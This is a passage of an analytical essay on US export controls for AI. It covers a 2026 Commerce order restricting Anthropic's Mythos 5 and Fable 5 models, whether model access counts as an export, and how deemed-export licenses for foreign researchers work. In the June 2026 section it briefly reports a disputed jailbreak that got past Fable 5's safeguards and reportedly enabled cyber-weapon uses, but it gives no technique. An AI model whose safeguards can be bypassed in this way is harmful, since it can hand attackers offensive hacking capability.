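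If a model's reply is an export, Khawam and Schnabel conclude that the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access, since the user is the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company might be liable even when a user tricked the model. That would be a heavy burden for a company running a public chatbot, because deciding whether a single technical answer is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about.

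The problem is more manageable inside a lab, where the employer can check employees' immigration status and log what they ask the models. But the models are riskier there, because the versions staff use before a release may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. Khawam and Schnabel recommend a technology control plan (TCP), the written procedures that universities and defense companies use to keep controlled technology from people who aren't authorized to receive it. For an AI lab, the plan would include comprehensive logs of internal model use and some screening of staff.

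Their examples concern weapons and dual-use products, but the same reasoning has an odd consequence for AI know-how. Suppose BIS listed a class of training methods, and the Indian engineer thought of a new method in that class herself. There would be no release, because nobody had revealed anything to her. But if the same method appeared in an internal model's answer to her question, the lab might have released controlled technology to her before anyone there knew the method existed. This could become common, since AI now does a growing share of research at the leading labs.

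### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It was a public version of Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model, and had safeguards meant to stop people from using Mythos's hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to deploy it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

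A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Lutnick required a license for any export of the two models, including any release to a foreign person in the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

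The 2026 order was an is-informed letter, so BIS didn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often come before broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Unlike those letters, which concerned particular customers, the Anthropic letter covered every foreign person in every country.

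The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce used the EAR's definition of "foreign person," which excludes green card holders, although news reports described the affected employees as non-citizens. Under the order, an engineer with a green card could therefore keep using the models, but a colleague on an H-1B visa could not.

Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. In the following weeks, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer interprets as an effort to comply.

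The government and Anthropic described the danger very differently. Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) names Amazon as the reported partner and quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

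Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. It argued in a statement that the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

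Without the technical evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whose account of the jailbreak was more accurate. But restricting access by nationality was a strange remedy. If a safeguard fails, it fails for Americans too, and a foreign intelligence service can find an American account to use. Rozenshtein pointed out that the order might also shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Some observers suspected another motive, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

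Commerce began to relax the order two weeks later. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter included no exemption for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could apparently use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, the less dangerous model, which had safeguards.

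On June 30, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). The order had lasted eighteen days.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the law on emerging technologies and lets Commerce set interim controls. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The second, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

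The second authority was a poor match for an order that also covered British and Canadian users. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that worry. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick never explained which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

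Even if both authorities were sound, they would let Commerce license only exports and other transfers that the law covers. That leaves open whether the model is exported when someone types a question into Fable 5, since the user receives a few paragraphs of text and the model stays on a server.

The government's case is strongest for model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a person access to them is probably a release. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, or train it further. A control on the weights would affect foreign employees who work with them directly, but not ordinary customers, who never receive them.

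The regulations don't settle whether model weights should be treated like object code, which the deemed export rule leaves out. Like object code, weights are numbers that a machine uses to run something, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. BIS avoided this difficulty in its short-lived control list entry, 4E091, by classifying weights as technology instead of software. That entry no longer exists, so a lab might now argue that weights are like object code. It would probably lose, since weights contain far more of what makes a model valuable than a compiled program usually does.

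An ordinary chat reply is the weakest case for a release of know-how. BIS issued advisory opinions on cloud services in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies have relied on them since. As the law firm Wiley summarizes the agency's position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company can host software on a US server and let people abroad use it without exporting anything, provided they can't download the software and don't receive code, a software license key or controlled technology. Fable users fit this description well, because they see no weights or source code and learn almost nothing about how Anthropic built the model.

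Commerce could argue that access to a model allows distillation, in which a developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs do this. The argument is a strong reason to worry about access, but a much weaker reason to count access as a "release". Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes work back from object code to something like the source, but BIS still doesn't treat handing over object code in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering isn't enough to make that a deemed export, the possibility of distillation shouldn't be enough for model access either.

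The exception for license keys may give the government a better argument, at least for customers abroad. Under § 734.19, a key that lets someone use controlled software needs the same authorization as the software. Customers who build products on Anthropic's models receive an access key that similarly lets them use the models. But nearly every cloud service gives its users a login, so this reading would nullify most of the three opinions. It also wouldn't help the government much with foreign nationals in the United States, where the object code exclusion still applies.

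Rozenshtein thinks one could argue that the models' replies are themselves controlled technology when they would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Khawam and Schnabel's reasoning supports the same conclusion. A reply is plainly released to the person who reads it, so this theory avoids the question about access. But Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models and didn't identify any listed item that their replies would help someone develop. Harvard Law Review also points out that a reply nobody has requested doesn't exist yet, so access to future replies looks like the potential access that BIS dismissed in 2016. The theory could support a license requirement for certain answers, but to justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

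Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might invoke the exclusion for published software, since it had made Fable 5 so widely available. But the company's stronger defense is that using the model doesn't release it to anyone, and if that's true, it's difficult to argue that use by millions of people amounts to publication.

Overall, Commerce seems to have had a reasonable claim over the weights and a poor one over everything else the order covered.

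### The lawsuit and the bill

No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). In its complaint, excerpted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it calls "integral to building and operating its platform".

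In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that an AI model is "informational material", which Congress has protected from some emergency sanctions.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic had chosen to negotiate instead of challenging the order in court. As a result, no court has ruled on whether using a model is an export, and Commerce could try the same theory again.

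Congress has been considering a bill that would make the theory unnecessary. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate "remote access" to a controlled item when the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Remote access means a foreign person's use of the item over a network from a different location. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page.

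Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power now. It is decent but not conclusive evidence, because Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote can't change what the 2018 Act means. BIS's own opinions are better evidence because they record how the agency understood the law for more than a decade.

The House-passed bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The previous December, Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons had introduced a Senate version, also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which went to the same committee. Unless both chambers pass the same bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

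If it became law, it could matter a good deal inside AI labs. The House text doesn't require the foreign person to be abroad. An engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who queries a model in an Oregon data center would seem to fit the definition, and so might one who opens a controlled design file on a distant server. BIS would still have to write a rule to use the power and keep two congressional committees informed while doing so.

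BIS has found a way to restrict some remote access without the bill. Its November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips if a party to the deal knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's announcement, describes the aim as closing a way around existing chip restrictions. The license requirement applies to the hardware, so BIS didn't have to declare that renting a computer is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old cloud position but doesn't abandon it. BIS took this less direct route only five months after the Anthropic letter, which suggests that the letter's theory hasn't become the agency's general policy.

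### From models to methods

Lutnick's June order imposed a license requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", but nothing in the published terms clearly extended it to the knowledge of how to make them. From June 12 to June 26, an Indian researcher at Anthropic needed a license to ask Mythos 5 a question, but apparently didn't need one to attend a meeting about how Anthropic had trained it, read the training code or help design its successor. If the government's aim was to protect AI know-how, this was close to the opposite of what it needed.

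A letter about methods would avoid the biggest legal doubt in June, which was whether using a model releases it. A researcher who explains a training method at a whiteboard clearly releases it to the people listening, so Commerce wouldn't need a new theory of access. Commerce would still need to defend its use of the emerging technology power, and § 744.22 would again be a bad fit for a requirement that covered every nationality.

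Secrecy would be a bigger problem for a letter restricting a training method than it was for the letter restricting the models. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16, four days after he sent it, but this did little harm because everyone already knew that Fable 5 existed. A leaked letter that described an unpublished training method could reveal the method to every lab in the world and make the control useless.

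Compliance would be harder too. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours by switching the models off for everyone, but a lab can't withdraw a method that its researchers already know. Some of those researchers would be foreign nationals who had learned it lawfully before the letter arrived. The lab could only control what it told them next, so it would have to keep them out of further work on the method until BIS granted a license.

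## How a license is applied for and decided

Suppose BIS has placed a class of AI training methods under 0E521, the temporary classification for newly controlled technology. A lab in San Francisco wants a new researcher, Lin, to work on one of them. Lin is a Chinese citizen who earned her first degree in Beijing, worked for two years at a Chinese AI company, spent seven months looking after her father, and then did a doctorate in Zurich. The lab can hire her without asking BIS, but it needs a license before anyone explains the method to her. Lin and the listing are invented to illustrate the real procedure.

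### The promise on the visa petition

The lab first deals with export controls in its immigration paperwork. To employ Lin on an H-1B visa, it files Form I-129 with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). In Part 6, it certifies that it has reviewed the export rules and either needs no license to release its technology to Lin, or needs one and will wait for it before releasing the technology. The certification applies to petitions for H-1B, H-1B1, L-1 and O-1A visas, according to *Revised Form I-129 Form Requires Petitioners Certify Compliance with Export Controls* (2011), a fact sheet from BIS and DDTC, the State Department office that licenses arms exports. Employers have had to complete it since February 20, 2011, as Carnegie Mellon University's *H-1B Visa Reviews* notes. The lab doesn't have to complete it for someone who joins on a student visa with practical training, but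 the license requirement still applies.

Lin's lab would tick the second box and so promise slightly more than the EAR require. As worded in Masuda Funai's *New Certification Requirement on Form I-129*, the employer "will prevent access" to the technology until it has the license. Leaving a folder unlocked is not a release under the EAR if Lin never opens it, but it is hard to reconcile with a signed promise to prevent access, so the lab should lock the folder.

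USCIS added the certification after years of complaints that Commerce wasn't using immigration data to find workers who might need licenses. *Export Controls* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, reported that about 361,000 foreign nationals already in the United States applied to switch to H-1B status in fiscal years 2004 to 2009, and that Commerce didn't screen those applications. The certification didn't solve this on its own, since USCIS couldn't track employers' answers electronically, as it told the auditors. Officials at Commerce, the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement still thought the certification could make the rules easier to enforce, partly by getting employers to try to comply. According to Commerce, a signed certification would rarely prove that an employer had broken the rules willfully, but it could support a charge of making a false statement.

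The main effect on a careful employer is probably that somebody has to look up the rules before hiring. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, Upadhyay (2026) warns technology companies not to treat the certification as a formality and puts the maximum civil fine under the EAR at more than $374,000 per violation.

### The file on Lin

The lab can't apply for the license until Lin has her visa. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the application must include copies of a current passport, visa and work authorization. The lab therefore has to sponsor her before it knows whether she will be allowed to do the job.

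Each application covers one person. If the lab lists two, BIS returns the application without action, so ten Chinese researchers on the same project mean ten applications. (This is stricter than it used to be. In 2011, according to GAO, one application could still list several people.)

The lab fills in an electronic form designed for shipments, so it has to list Lin as the "ultimate consignee" and give the method a dollar value, though BIS accepts a nominal $1. The lab needs to take more care in describing how she will use the method, and BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not enough.

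In a separate letter of explanation, the lab says where Lin will work, what she will do with the method, what kind of contact she will have with others who use it, and what the lab hopes to gain from her. It must also describe the limits of the technology it wants to release and state whether anything comparable is available abroad. A factory can answer these questions fairly easily, but a lab with a secret training method would have to describe part of it in writing for several government departments, and it can't know whether a rival in Beijing has already found the same thing. BIS wants only a brief statement on foreign availability, so a vague answer might be enough.

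Under BIS's *Part 750*, a license covers only the technology, uses and people in the application and its supporting letters, so the lab has to be precise about the limits. Research tends to change direction, and if Lin's experiments lead her to a second listed method that the lab didn't describe, the lab has to go back to BIS.

Most of what BIS learns about Lin herself comes from her resume. It must give her place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residency she holds, and the name and address of each school and employer. For each job, the lab describes her tasks and the technical skills she acquired. The resume also lists her research, publications, and any military service, voluntary or compulsory, with her rank and duties. It must explain every gap, including the seven months she spent with her father.

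BIS also asks about any ties Lin has to the United States, such as family or property, but the guidelines include no similar question about relatives in China. The explanation of the seven-month gap may be the only part of the file that mentions her father.

### The control plan

The lab also has to submit a technology control plan. In its FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists six elements that it looks for, without saying what any of them should contain. For Lin's lab they might look like this:

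- Management commitment to export compliance: a written policy, and an executive with the authority to stop a project.
- A physical security plan: closed rooms for talks about the listed method.
- An information security plan: permissions on the code repository, the chat channels and the internal AI assistant.
- Personnel screening procedures: at a minimum, a record of who is a foreign person and which country each counts as coming from.
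- A training and awareness program: lessons for researchers on where the listed method begins.
- A self-evaluation program: regular checks of the access logs.

The screening element is the most open-ended. A lab could check only citizenship records and the government's lists of restricted parties, or it could investigate everyone's background. The FAQs leave the choice to the employer. According to the 2024 guidelines, the plan's main purpose is to keep the licensed technology from foreign persons who have no authorization for it, so the lab writes it largely to protect the method from Lin's unlicensed foreign colleagues.

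### Four departments and ninety days

BIS has nine days from registering the application to check that it is complete and that the lab has classified the method correctly. It can then decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense and State would probably want to review this one, because they must agree before BIS puts anything in 0E521.

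In 2011, GAO described how each agency reviews a deemed export case. Defense looks at technical, policy and intelligence concerns, and for people from certain countries it sometimes asks the Defense Intelligence Agency for information. Energy relies mainly on its national laboratories and concentrates on nuclear uses. State considers whether the technology could contribute to weapons proliferation, and its consular bureau passes on some of what visa applicants disclose. The FBI searches its records if Commerce asks, and BIS itself reviews any available intelligence.

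The reviewing departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. One that wants a denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case climbs through a series of committees, each with its own deadline:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
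| Departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, which is how long BIS has to resolve any application or refer it to the President. But Lin could easily wait longer, because the clock stops while BIS negotiates conditions with the lab or waits for it to answer questions. The clock can also stop for a pre-license check, in which officials establish who the recipient is and whether the application is accurate.

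If BIS decides to refuse, it sends the lab a letter of intent to deny within five days. The letter gives the legal basis, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and as much of the specific reasoning as national security allows. If the problem is an intelligence report about Lin, the lab may never learn what it has to rebut. The lab has 20 days to respond. If BIS doesn't change its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the lab has another 45 days to appeal.

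### The standard for approval

BIS's policy is to approve a deemed export application if there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorized users or uses, and if the applicant accepts the conditions. Besides the risk of giving Lin access, BIS considers the licensing policy for the technology, which usually depends on the country.

Lin's chances would depend heavily on the policy BIS attached to the method. Under BIS's *Part 742*, reviewers consider items in the temporary class case by case and ask whether a release could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that upsets a regional balance. Lin might do better if BIS later moved the method to an ordinary national security entry. For China, the policy there is generally to approve civil uses by civil users, with a presumption of denial for anything that would contribute materially to weapons. But BIS could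 instead copy its 2024 controls on quantum computing and some advanced chip technology, which carry a presumption of denial for China and of approval for close allies. Where more than one national security policy applies, BIS uses the most restrictive.

So BIS might have largely decided Lin's case when it wrote the entry, before anyone had read her resume. BIS could still grant a license despite the presumption of denial, and the lab could use the optional part of the resume to argue that she has rare skills. But the lab would have to overcome that presumption, whereas the ordinary policy for an Indian colleague with the same resume is approval.

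Some of the official factors also fit a person badly. Under the ordinary policy for China, reviewers consider how effective the importing country's export controls are and whether its government diverts civil imports to military use. These factors make sense for a machine tool being shipped to Shenzhen, but when the application concerns a researcher in San Francisco, they give the same result for every Chinese citizen. Other factors depend on the individual, such as the reliability of the parties and any involvement in military activities, so Lin's own record could help or hurt her.

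### Living with the license

A license generally lasts four years, but Lin's is valid only while her visa and work authorization are. Once a year the lab has to report whether her immigration or job status has changed. If she has left, the lab must say why and whether she has gone to another employer or out of the country, as far as it knows. BIS then ends the reporting requirement. BIS warns that employers often report "no change" when a visa has expired, which can put them in breach of the license.

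Lin has to certify in writing that she understands the license's terms and won't pass the method on without BIS's authorization where the EAR require it. The lab has to set up procedures that keep her within the license's limits.

BIS can add technical conditions to these standard ones. GAO's examples include bans on unmonitored use of high-performance computers, on helping to design computers above a certain performance level, and on seeing technical data about advanced microprocessors. Defense officials told the auditors that in many cases their willingness to recommend approval depended on such conditions. A condition for Lin might let her run experiments with the listed method but not see the data recipe for the lab's largest model. That would be a useful compromise if the lab could keep the two apart, which is doubtful when the same team works on both.

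If someone made a false or misleading statement in the application or concealed a material fact, BIS treats the license as void from the day it was issued. Everything the lab had taught Lin about the method would then count as an unlicensed export. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice.

If Lin gets a green card in the third year, the lab uploads a copy and BIS ends the yearly reports. The lab no longer needs a license, because showing technology to a US permanent resident is not an export. Lin may know far more about the method by then than she did when the lab applied, but BIS no longer has any reason under the EAR to review her access. She still can't send the method to China or explain it to an unlicensed foreign colleague, because she would then be the exporter, as a US citizen would be.

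### What the reviewers would know about Lin

The reviewers would have a good account of Lin's career, including what she did at a Chinese AI company. They could look into whether the company or her university had military ties, and compare her publications with the dates of her jobs. They could also search for her name in intelligence files, visa records and, if Commerce asked, FBI records, none of which are open to an ordinary employer.

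They would learn much less about anything that doesn't belong on a resume. The guidelines include no questions about debts, income from abroad, contact with former colleagues or approaches from foreign officials, and they don't provide for an interview with Lin or with people who know her. The lab assembles the file and has an interest in getting the license.

Government records help only if someone has already noticed the foreign national. In 2005 testimony cited by GAO, the head of the US counterintelligence office said that people other than known intelligence officers did much of the collecting of US technology. The government knew little about when people who came for apparently legitimate business had other aims. Its databases have presumably improved since then, but a search that finds nothing is still weak evidence about a 29-year-old who has never lived in the United States.

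The reviewers also might not hear about later changes. If Lin's old employer began paying her in the second year, or officials in China pressured her father, the lab could still truthfully report "no change".

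## How the rule has worked in other industries

US employers file roughly 1,500 deemed export applications a year, and BIS refuses almost none of them. Government auditors have complained since 2000 that the number looks low given how many work visas the US issues, but they never established how many visa holders handle listed technology. In the chip industry, the closest parallel to AI, BIS decided in 2022 not to apply its most important new controls on China to foreign employees.

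### Who gets licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed an estimated 1,500 applications to release technology to foreign nationals in 2022, compared with about 39,000 applications of other kinds. The estimate comes from a report on trade with Taiwan. BIS reviewed six applications to release technology to Taiwanese nationals that year, which it put at 0.4% of all such applications worldwide. Because that percentage is rounded, the total could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 1,700. It includes some applications for releases in third countries. BIS's latest annual reports have no separate figures for deemed exports, and the newest dedicated report listed on its statistics page covers 2018 to 2022.

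The number of deemed export cases that the Bureau of Industry and Security processes each year hasn't grown much in twenty years. It processed 1,026 in fiscal year 2001 and 1,016 the year after, according to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*, which attributed the small drop to weaker hiring.

Refusals are very rare in all the available figures. The 2001 figures below come from the law firm Siskind Susser's summary of a GAO report, the Chinese ones from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), and the Indian ones from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

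| Applications | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| All nationalities, 2001 | 825 | 3 |
| Chinese nationals, 2020 | 482 | 3 |
| Indian nationals, 2020 | 103 | 0 |
| Taiwanese nationals, 2022 | 6 | 0 |

Chinese nationals have long been the largest group. They made up more than 70% of the people BIS approved in 2001, according to *Congress' Agency Finds Problems with Tech Export Controls* (2002), a government news text.

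A refusal rate below 1% overstates how easy it is to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also returns applications without action, often because they are incomplete or unnecessary, and it returned 11 of the 103 Indian applications. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that counting these returns changes the approval rate. According to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS approved 85% of 37,943 applications for licenses of all kinds, returned 13% and denied 2%. Excluding the returns, the approval rate would be 98%.

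Employers also choose when to apply for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Statement to Accompany HFAC Data Disclosure* (2023), about licenses for listed Chinese companies, cautions that exporters mostly apply when they expect approval. The same is probably true of employers, since a company that expects a refusal can hire someone else or give the person different work. The licensing statistics don't include those decisions.

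The appeals process is also used less often than its many steps suggest. In fiscal year 2023, 614 applications of all kinds, or about one in 60, went to the Operating Committee because the departments disagreed. Only 45, or about one in 840 of all applications, went on to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.

### The slowdown

Licensing has become a lot slower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 26 days to process an application earlier in the decade, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export enforcement measures see big jump*, and 38 days in fiscal year 2023. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts the average at 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023. It describes its pace as expeditious, since the legal benchmark is 90 days, and notes that a 43-day government shutdown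 held up reviews.

On these figures, most of the increase since 2023 had happened by the end of 2024. But the average covers only applications that BIS finished, so it leaves out pending ones, however long they have waited. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey with 31 respondents, reports applications pending for one to two years. Of the companies surveyed, 56% said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months. The council represents companies that want these licenses, and those with delayed applications are more likely to answer a survey about delays. Still, its findings are compatible with BIS's average, because the survey includes pending applications.

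Other accounts describe an agency under strain. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that officials told licensing officers to stop all processing for a time in early 2025. It cites industry data showing that licenses to send chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of that year. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions heavy staff turnover.

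None of these figures covers deemed exports alone, and those applications could be processed faster or slower than the average. But the same agency handles them, and an AI lab that needed licenses for dozens of researchers would join the same queue.

### A million visas and three thousand licenses

The suspicion that employers skip the licensing step dates back to at least March 2000, when the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found few license applications compared with the number of H-1B visas.

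In 2011, GAO published the most detailed comparison of visas and deemed export licenses, using Department of Homeland Security and Commerce records for fiscal years 2004 to 2009. The government had approved visas for about 1.05 million people from 13 "countries of concern" to work in engineering, computing, the physical sciences or the life sciences. Deemed export licenses covered 3,178, or one person for every 330 visas. GAO also interviewed representatives of 33 companies, universities and other organizations in Washington, Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

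The public version of the report withholds the countries' names, but two are easy to guess. One country accounted for 818,000 of the visas and 444 of the licensed people, and is almost certainly India. Another, presumably China, had 149,000 visas and 2,184 licensed people. Someone from the second country was therefore about 27 times as likely to have a license:

$$\frac{2{,}184 / 149{,}000}{444 / 818{,}000} \approx 27$$

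The gap makes sense under a rule based on the engineer's country, since employers need a license for far more technologies when the engineer is Chinese. It would be hard to explain if license numbers mainly reflected how many foreign engineers work with sensitive technology.

Commerce objected to the comparison, pointing out that only 0.3% of ordinary exports need a Commerce license, about the same as the ratio of licensed people to visas. It concluded that the number of deemed export licenses was about right. GAO correctly replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two ratios should match. Commerce had a better argument in its other explanations, which included a license exception that let employers release some technology to nationals of three of the 13 countries. GAO itself acknowledged that a work visa doesn't imply a need for a license. For example, a programmer at an insurance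 company counts toward the million but probably never sees anything on the control list.

Employers sometimes apply for deemed export licenses they don't need. On Commerce's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37, which Commerce processed over 17 months before telling the agency that it no longer needed to apply. The confusion was about BIS's six-part definition of "use" technology. If Commerce's own officials can disagree about whether a government laboratory needs a license, some companies have presumably failed to apply for licenses they did need.

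### Why auditors distrusted the system

Auditors also found that Commerce did little to look for missing license applications. In fiscal year 2001 it screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad and referred around 160 to its field offices. But as GAO had reported in 2002, the screening missed people who changed immigration status inside the United States, such as an engineer who went straight from a doctorate at Stanford to a chip company.

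By 2009 Commerce was screening only 150 visa applications a year, and it referred just one. Officials told GAO that following leads and intelligence produced better investigations than searching a huge database, but they provided no documentation to support this. Their argument is plausible, since the old method had turned up only about three cases per thousand applications. But an agency that relies on leads will mostly find violations that someone has already noticed.

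GAO's other main complaint in 2002 was that Commerce had no program to check whether employers followed the conditions that BIS attaches to almost every deemed export license. Commerce told GAO that its monitoring was effective but agreed to look into the recommendations, according to GAO's one-page summary. It set up a program in 2006 and dropped it after fiscal year 2007, citing competing priorities and tight budgets. Defense officials had often agreed to licenses because of these conditions, but for much of this period nobody checked whether employers followed them.

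*Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), a report by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, states its main conclusion in its title. The inspectors examined licensing data and interviewed officials at companies, universities and government laboratories. They found that BIS's outreach mostly reached organizations that already applied for licenses. They also found that BIS had approved licenses for Iranian and Iraqi nationals despite a presumption of denial, which could mean that reviewers looked carefully at individuals or that the policy was weaker than it sounded.

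GAO found the same problem with outreach seven years later. Commerce had planned to contact about 300 companies and universities in 2007 and 2008, but it ran short of money and reached about 11% of them. Most of the organizations GAO visited said many small and mid-size companies, especially in biotechnology, didn't know the rule existed. At the time, the San Francisco Bay Area alone had close to 500 biotechnology companies. AI startups today are in a similar position, since their field has grown quickly and most have had little reason to learn about export controls.

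Commerce eventually made some of the changes the auditors wanted, improving outreach and setting up a program to monitor license conditions, according to GAO's follow-up page. But the page still lists one of the two 2011 recommendations as closed and not implemented.

### The country-of-birth proposal

In 2004, the inspector general also challenged BIS's practice of looking only at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under that practice, an engineer who grew up in Iran, studied at a military university there, and then became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The inspector general wanted BIS to consider earlier ties, and in 2005 BIS asked for public comments on using country of birth instead.

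Universities were alarmed, partly because the inspector general also wanted a broader definition of "use". That change would have required many laboratories to get licenses for foreign researchers who worked with controlled equipment, even when the research itself was exempt. The *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), a joint document from the Association of American Universities and COGR, an association of research universities, said the recommendations caused "grave concern".

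The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew the proposal in May 2006 after companies and universities objected. BIS guidance confirms that the agency kept the existing test.

I think this was the right decision, though the inspector general had identified a real gap. The problem was about people's histories, and birthplace is only a small part of those. A birthplace test would catch the engineer in the example, but it would also catch someone who left Tehran at age two. It would miss someone born in London who later spent ten years at an Iranian weapons laboratory. And unless BIS also changed the definition of a foreign person, it would still exempt every green card holder.

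Instead of adopting the proposal, Commerce asked an outside panel, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, to review the whole policy. According to GAO's summary, the committee's December 2007 report said that the controls can significantly strengthen national security by keeping advanced civilian technology from foreign militaries, but warned that they place burdens on US companies and universities that their competitors abroad don't face. The committee reported that 65% of US manufacturers were short of qualified staff, particularly engineers and scientists, and that foreign workers could fill many of those jobs. It proposed replacing the rule with a narrower one. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on some of the recommendations, according to its *Fiscal Year 2008 Annual Report*, but the rule's basic structure survived.

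### How chip companies handle it

Computing and chip companies have long been among the main users of deemed export licenses. From 2004 to 2009, computers accounted for 32% of the technologies in approved licenses, telecommunications and information security for 26%, and electronics for 25%, according to GAO.

A chip company that hires a Chinese engineer has to work out which of its technologies need a license for China and keep her away from them until it gets the license. Until then, she can work with published material, or on products and processes below the control thresholds. For example, the company might let her test an older chip but deny her access to the design files for a new manufacturing tool. Chip companies can often separate work this way because many control list entries refer to measurable features of a product, and because the companies already divide work among specialized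 teams.

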